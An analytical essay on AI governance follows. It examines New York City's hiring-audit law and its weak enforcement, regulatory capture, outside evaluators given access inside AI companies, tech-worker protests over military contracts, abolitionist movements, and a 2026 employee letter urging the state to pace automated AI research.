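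The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

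For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, of which only 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to applicants. The 373 without posted audits did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example if its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

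The published audits also have problems. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An employer may rely on data pooled from other companies, so its audit might include few or none of its own applicants. Some auditors used test data instead, and one set of test scores came from a random number generator.

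Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 30 in 120, or 25%, and the impact ratio to 0.63. If the tool selected them all, the rate would rise to 50 in 120, or 42%, and women would be the most selected group, with a ratio of 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Under this kind of worst-case assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

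Enforcement was also poor. In December 2025 DiNapoli published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and called its enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists inaccurate compliance reviews and problems in handling complaints among the reasons. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to DiNapoli's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants most need a regulator in those cases, because they do not know there is anything to complain about.

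### Capture, drafting and enforcement

Regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces rules that serve private interests, explains part of this failure. Gerchick and colleagues summarise an earlier study of the public comments on the law, which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of the tools the law covers. That definition lets employers decide that the law does not apply to them. Lobbying also helped to keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits.

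The law's other weaknesses can be explained without lobbying. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere, so it placed the duty on employers, who often cannot see how the software works or what data trained it. It did not set up a central register of audits. The law also gives employers a reason not to disclose audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case, which a bad audit might prompt, could cost far more.

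The department's failures are enforcement problems. More staff and better investigations would help find employers that hide their tools, but wouldn't affect employers that the definition exempts. The chapter's thesis applies best to the definition. If every weakness in the law counted as capture, the city would have no reason to expect a register or a better-run department to help, yet it could try both without first defeating the industry.

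### Assessors inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outside assessors much closer access than New York's auditors usually get. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

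Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot refuse them. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, much as Axon's ethics board depended on Axon's consent. New York, by contrast, can order an audit but cannot make a software company show the auditor its model.

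## Whether the general conclusion follows, and the alternatives proposed

A regulator could combine New York's power to order audits with the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic. Stark and colleagues point out that companies and governments can also combine mechanisms for the opposite purpose, using one to undercut another or to delay oversight. Their general argument starts here:

1. Governance mechanisms interact, so the powerful can use one to weaken or delay another.
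2. The people who shape the mechanisms mostly belong to the companies, states and expert groups that gain from AI.
3. These people confine debate to the design of AI and leave out whether to build it and who profits.
4. Reforms that rely on the mechanisms therefore risk co-optation and failure.

Mechanisms do interact, and one can delay another. The EU probably postponed its requirements for high-risk AI partly because technical standards were late. But mechanisms can also strengthen each other. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini measured racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition, then testified about it in Congress. In *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*, Schelenz (2025) credits this activism with shaping attempts to regulate the technology. Whether the interaction helps or harms depends on who controls the mechanisms.

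Industry has a large say in AI governance. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures in Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Most of the people Corporate Europe Observatory identified on the EU's standards committee also came from corporations and consultancies. City bans on face recognition are an exception, since social justice groups often prompted them.

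The bans and the Council of Europe's treaty are also exceptions to the claim that debate goes no further than design. The complaint about profit is stronger. Munro's point that a society can respect human rights and still be very unequal applies equally to fairness tests and technical standards.

### Three versions of the conclusion

Even with these exceptions, the premises are enough to show a risk. Stark and colleagues also state their conclusion in two other ways, which need different evidence.

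| Wording | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of mechanism has "reinforced and supported" corporate and state power | Companies or states gained power that they would otherwise lack | A kind of mechanism that left them with less power |
| Reforms that rely on the mechanisms "risk cooptation and failure" | A plausible route to co-optation, and some cases | Safeguards that reliably block the route |
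| No mechanism is "entirely antithetical" to the economy that produces AI | Any respect in which each mechanism fits that economy | A mechanism that conflicts with it in every respect |

To show that a mechanism reinforced power, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Better accuracy probably helped companies sell face recognition, but when a city bans it, they lose a customer. A defender of the chapter could reply that bans make the remaining uses look respectable, but would need evidence, such as higher sales elsewhere. Stark, Greene and Hoffmann mostly interpret documents and other scholars' work, so they do not show that all six kinds of mechanism reinforced power.

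The risk of co-optation has much better support, such as the examples of Axon's ethics board and the definition in Local Law 144. But people deciding whether to back a reform also need to know how often co-optation happens, and whether other strategies, or doing nothing, would be worse.

The third version is true of almost anything, including laws against child labour, which are not entirely antithetical to capitalism either. A mechanism can fit the present economy and still do a great deal of good, as an example in Watson, Mökander and Floridi's *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (2024) suggests. In 2019 researchers found racial bias in a health screening algorithm that affects millions of Americans. Correcting it would leave the American health insurance system unchanged, but according to simulations it would nearly triple the number of Black patients who receive attention for chronic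 illnesses.

To get from these criticisms to radical alternatives, Stark and colleagues need the further premise that the main harms come from the economy itself and will keep returning until it changes. They hold something like this view. They write that just AI cannot rest on the values of what the philosopher Gilles Deleuze called the "society of control", in which states and companies manage people's lives through digital systems. But they assert this more than they argue for it. A reader who disagrees could accept nearly every criticism in the chapter and still prefer reform.

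### Influence and capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A bad law that no company wanted is therefore not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good law. Some industry participation is desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have.

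In early 2024 the team interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions. In 15 of them, experts described companies influencing which issues policymakers take up, and in 10 they described influence through academic research. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the extent of its influence. Interviewees also named 14 different goals for regulation, which suggests why capture is hard to diagnose, since people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about which outcomes go against it.

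Abeba Birhane, whose work on algorithmic colonialism Stark and colleagues cite, is more pessimistic. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, from lobbying and revolving-door jobs to ignoring existing law. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common narrative defending industry's position, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

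The numbers depend heavily on the choice of articles. The researchers drew 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found lobbying in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. Classification was also difficult. Two people read each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 they identified no mechanism in common. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on.

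Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. By Wei and colleagues' definition, a report of lobbying shows capture only if there is also evidence that the lobbying led to a harmful policy. The 249 instances are therefore leads to investigate. They make the risk of co-optation more concrete by showing how it could happen, but they cannot by themselves support the team's call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

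### The case for imperfect reforms

Watson and colleagues object to what they call sociotechnical scepticism, a narrative that emphasises the unacceptable risks of AI. They argue that its strong form leaves no room for comparing particular policies or for improving an imperfect situation when information is incomplete. They recommend "sociotechnical pragmatism", which means experimenting with technical design and structural reform, and letting the people concerned decide which errors they can tolerate.

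Stark and colleagues welcome bans, see promise in impact assessments and hope to improve human rights law, so for most of the chapter they are not strong sceptics. The objection applies better to their ending, where they reach the same verdict on everything from bias metrics to international law.

Pragmatists face their own difficulty, because somebody must choose the options that people get to consider. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that AI companies tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow matters, such as a user interface, and can leave out any question that threatens their business. Cohen and Suzor think the public also needs the means to challenge decisions from outside. People must therefore be able to organise and get information from independent sources, and no single body should hold all the power to make and enforce the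 rules.

Another objection concerns "ethics bashing", the legal scholar Elettra Bietti's term for dismissing ethics because companies misuse it. Calling an arrangement unjust is already an ethical claim, so critics can hardly do without ethics. Stark, Greene and Hoffmann seem to agree, since they want to overhaul professional ethics rather than abandon it.

Critics can be co-opted too. In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) observe that people who once criticised the industry now earn a living by teaching AI ethics. They include themselves, since their book began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars and they knew AI ethics was easy to fund. If the danger of co-optation were reason enough to give up a practice, scholars would have to give up criticism as well.

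Schelenz argues for a continuum of action, from structural critique to small strategic steps. On this view, Buolamwini's testimony was worthwhile because it helped reduce the worst discrimination, although it left the underlying causes in place. Some small steps also make later ones easier. For example, a rule that the city council must approve every camera purchase gives opponents another chance to object each time, whereas a more accurate camera gives residents no new power.

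### Workers who refuse to build

Stark and colleagues offer two movements as alternatives. One of them, Tech Won't Build It, formed in 2018 among employees who opposed their companies' work for the US military and immigration authorities. It began at Google and spread to Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir.

These workers claimed a say because of their role in production. An ethics board member has a seat because of their expertise, and a company can appoint someone else. Engineers can back their demand for workplace democracy with the threat of stopping work, which would cost the company money.

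The first dispute was over Project Maven. Stark and colleagues describe it as a contract for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon used it to analyse drone footage for targeting. According to *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021), someone, probably an employee, leaked Google's role to the news site Gizmodo. More than 3,000 employees then signed a letter of protest, and management announced that Google would leave the project. Similar letters failed elsewhere in 2018. Microsoft went ahead with its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract, and Amazon kept selling face recognition to police and AI for oil extraction.

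Google also published its AI principles, which came just too late for the 2019 study and included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The workers' victory thus produced a values statement, with clearer red lines than most of the statements in the study. Google dropped the pledge less than seven years later, on 4 February 2025, when it replaced the principles with vaguer ones, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes.

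In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said the Pentagon had no enforceable duty to comply. Close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest, later rising to about 1,000. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that management told staff Google "proudly" works with the military.

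The workers had lost much of their leverage since Maven. In 2021 Cihon and colleagues attributed that leverage to a shortage of AI talent and warned that it could fade. By 2026 Google employees described layoffs and cost-cutting, and a former employee who had resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Automation may weaken the workers further, because those whose claim rests on their role in production have less to withhold if AI can take over that role. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code.

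Competition is another obstacle, because a rival can take any contract that one company's employees block. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees tried to get around this with a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Both companies still signed agreements with the Pentagon. But after employees protested and customers boycotted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

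A union might give workers more durable influence. In May 2026 staff at Google DeepMind in London asked Google to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 people. They wanted Google to restore its old pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. In a ballot of staff who already belonged to one of the unions, 98% supported the bid, but the wider staff had not voted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Two of the demands are for mechanisms that Stark and colleagues criticise, a values statement and an ethics board, but with a recognised union Google would have to answer to an organised workforce if it broke its word.

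Even a strong union would represent only its members. AI researchers in London have no mandate from the people a drone films, or from the low-paid workers elsewhere who label the data.

### The Movement for Black Lives

The other movement, Black Lives Matter, comes from people who live under surveillance. It began in 2013, after a jury acquitted George Zimmerman of murdering Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. The Movement for Black Lives has an abolitionist policy platform, meaning it wants to end police, prisons and the surveillance that serves them rather than reform them.

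The platform covers many of the same technologies as the ethics statements, but its drafters reasoned in a different order. People who write an ethics statement usually start from an abstract principle that applies to everyone, such as fairness. The movement starts from the history of police violence against Black people and their imprisonment in colonial societies, and from an ideal community without prisons, then works back to general principles, policies and campaigns. In the hypothetical city with watch-list cameras, someone who starts from fairness would ask for equal error rates, while an abolitionist would ask how residents could be safe without police or a watch list, and why the city should buy the cameras at all.

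For AI, the movement proposes more democratic control over which technologies public bodies buy and use. This can be effective because a council that controls the budget can block a purchase, but the council can't stop a shop or a federal agency from buying the same product.

Democratic control and abolition can also conflict, as when New Orleans relaxed its ban on face recognition. Cohen and Suzor point out that a majority may not recognise a threat that mainly affects a marginalised group. This is a traditional argument for rights that no majority can remove, so abolitionists may need human rights law as well as elections.

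Officials could co-opt public oversight by holding hearings and then approving everything. Companies can also adopt a movement's cause for commercial reasons. In 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to police. Cihon and colleagues think the companies may have been competing for customers as public opinion changed, though they may also have followed each other's good example. Whatever the motive, Amazon stopped these sales under the pressure of mass protest, after its own employees had failed to get it to do so in 2018.

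The abolitionist movement has a better claim than tech workers to speak for those whom police surveillance harms most. Stark and colleagues do not discuss how many Black residents share its goal of abolition, or who decides when residents disagree. Stark and colleagues also treat both movements more leniently than the governance mechanisms, describing the movements mainly by their aims but asking whose power the mechanisms have served in practice. Neither alternative would clearly pass the "entirely antithetical" test, because a union bargains with an employer and a city council chooses among products for sale.

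### Employees who ask the state to act

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this work. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

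They turned to the state because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A government can bind every company in its territory, and governments together could bind more. The employees who opposed Google's Pentagon contract could not easily turn to the government, because it was the customer.

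Unlike Tech Won't Build It, the letter had the support of its signatories' employers. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The letter contains no threat to stop work. Its signatories were also a small minority of staff. By one estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, they made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026).

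Much of the letter fits the moral background that Greene and colleagues described. In it, technical insiders raise a concern on behalf of all humanity and do not mention who profits. But they treat the pace of development as something people can choose, which was rare in the seven statements.

Companies could still co-opt the proposal. In the economist George Stigler's account of regulatory capture, established firms support strict rules because the rules keep new competitors out. Large AI companies could likewise press for limits that suit their plans and burden smaller rivals. No such rules existed when the letter appeared, so the letter itself cannot be a case of capture by Wei and colleagues' definition. Evidence of capture would be in the details of any later rules, such as which companies they exempt and who checks compliance.

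In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws put the responsibility back on the companies, calling on them to work together. They wrote in a letter that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Working together may be hard without government help. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, had noted that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, and companies cannot exempt themselves from competition law.
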